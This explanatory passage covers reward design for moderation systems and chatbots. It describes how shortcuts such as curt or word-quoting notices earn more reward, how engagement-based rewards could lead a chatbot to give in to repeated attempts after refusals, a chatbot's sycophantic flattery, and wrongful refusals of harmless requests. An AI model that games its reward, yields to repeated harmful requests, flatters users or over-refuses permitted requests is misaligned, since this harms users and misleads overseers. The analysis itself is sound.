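A platform that trains on later behaviour can make harmful shortcuts less rewarding. In the notice example, suppose the reward falls by *c* for each harmless message lost. The explanation still earns 3, but the curt notice now earns 5 − 45*c*, which is less than 3 if *c* is above about 0.044. The notice that quotes the caught words still earns 6. To lower that reward, reviewers would have to sample the messages the filter lets through, so that the reward counts harmful messages instead of flagged ones. That notice would then earn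 0, and the explanation would earn the most.

Penalising a moderation system for lost messages also rewards it for keeping people active. This favours tolerating an abusive user who writes a lot, unless the reward also accounts for the people that user drives away. With chatbots, it could favour giving in to the repeated attempts that Kireyev found after refusals.

Counting departures also misses people who withdraw only partly. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed a chatbot's flattery, stopped confiding in it and used it only for practical tasks. Because they still used the chatbot, a measure based on return rates would count them as satisfied.

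Wrongful refusals need a separate penalty, because some users will stay after a chatbot refuses them by mistake. Suppose the penalty is 1 for answering a harmful request and *w* for refusing a harmless one. As in the earlier example of hateful posts, these penalties set the threshold. The chatbot should refuse when the probability of harm, *p*, is above *w*/(1 + *w*), which is 20% if *w* is 0.25 and 50% if *w* is 1. Data on users' behaviour can help estimate *p*, but someone has to choose *w*, and a harmful answer may endanger people who aren't users.

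A platform could combine the two penalties by counting only departures that follow a mistaken decision. The system would be penalized if a nurse gave up after a wrongful refusal, but not if a harasser left after a justified ban. Reviewers would first have to judge whether each decision was right, so even this long-term reward would depend on accurate labels for individual messages.
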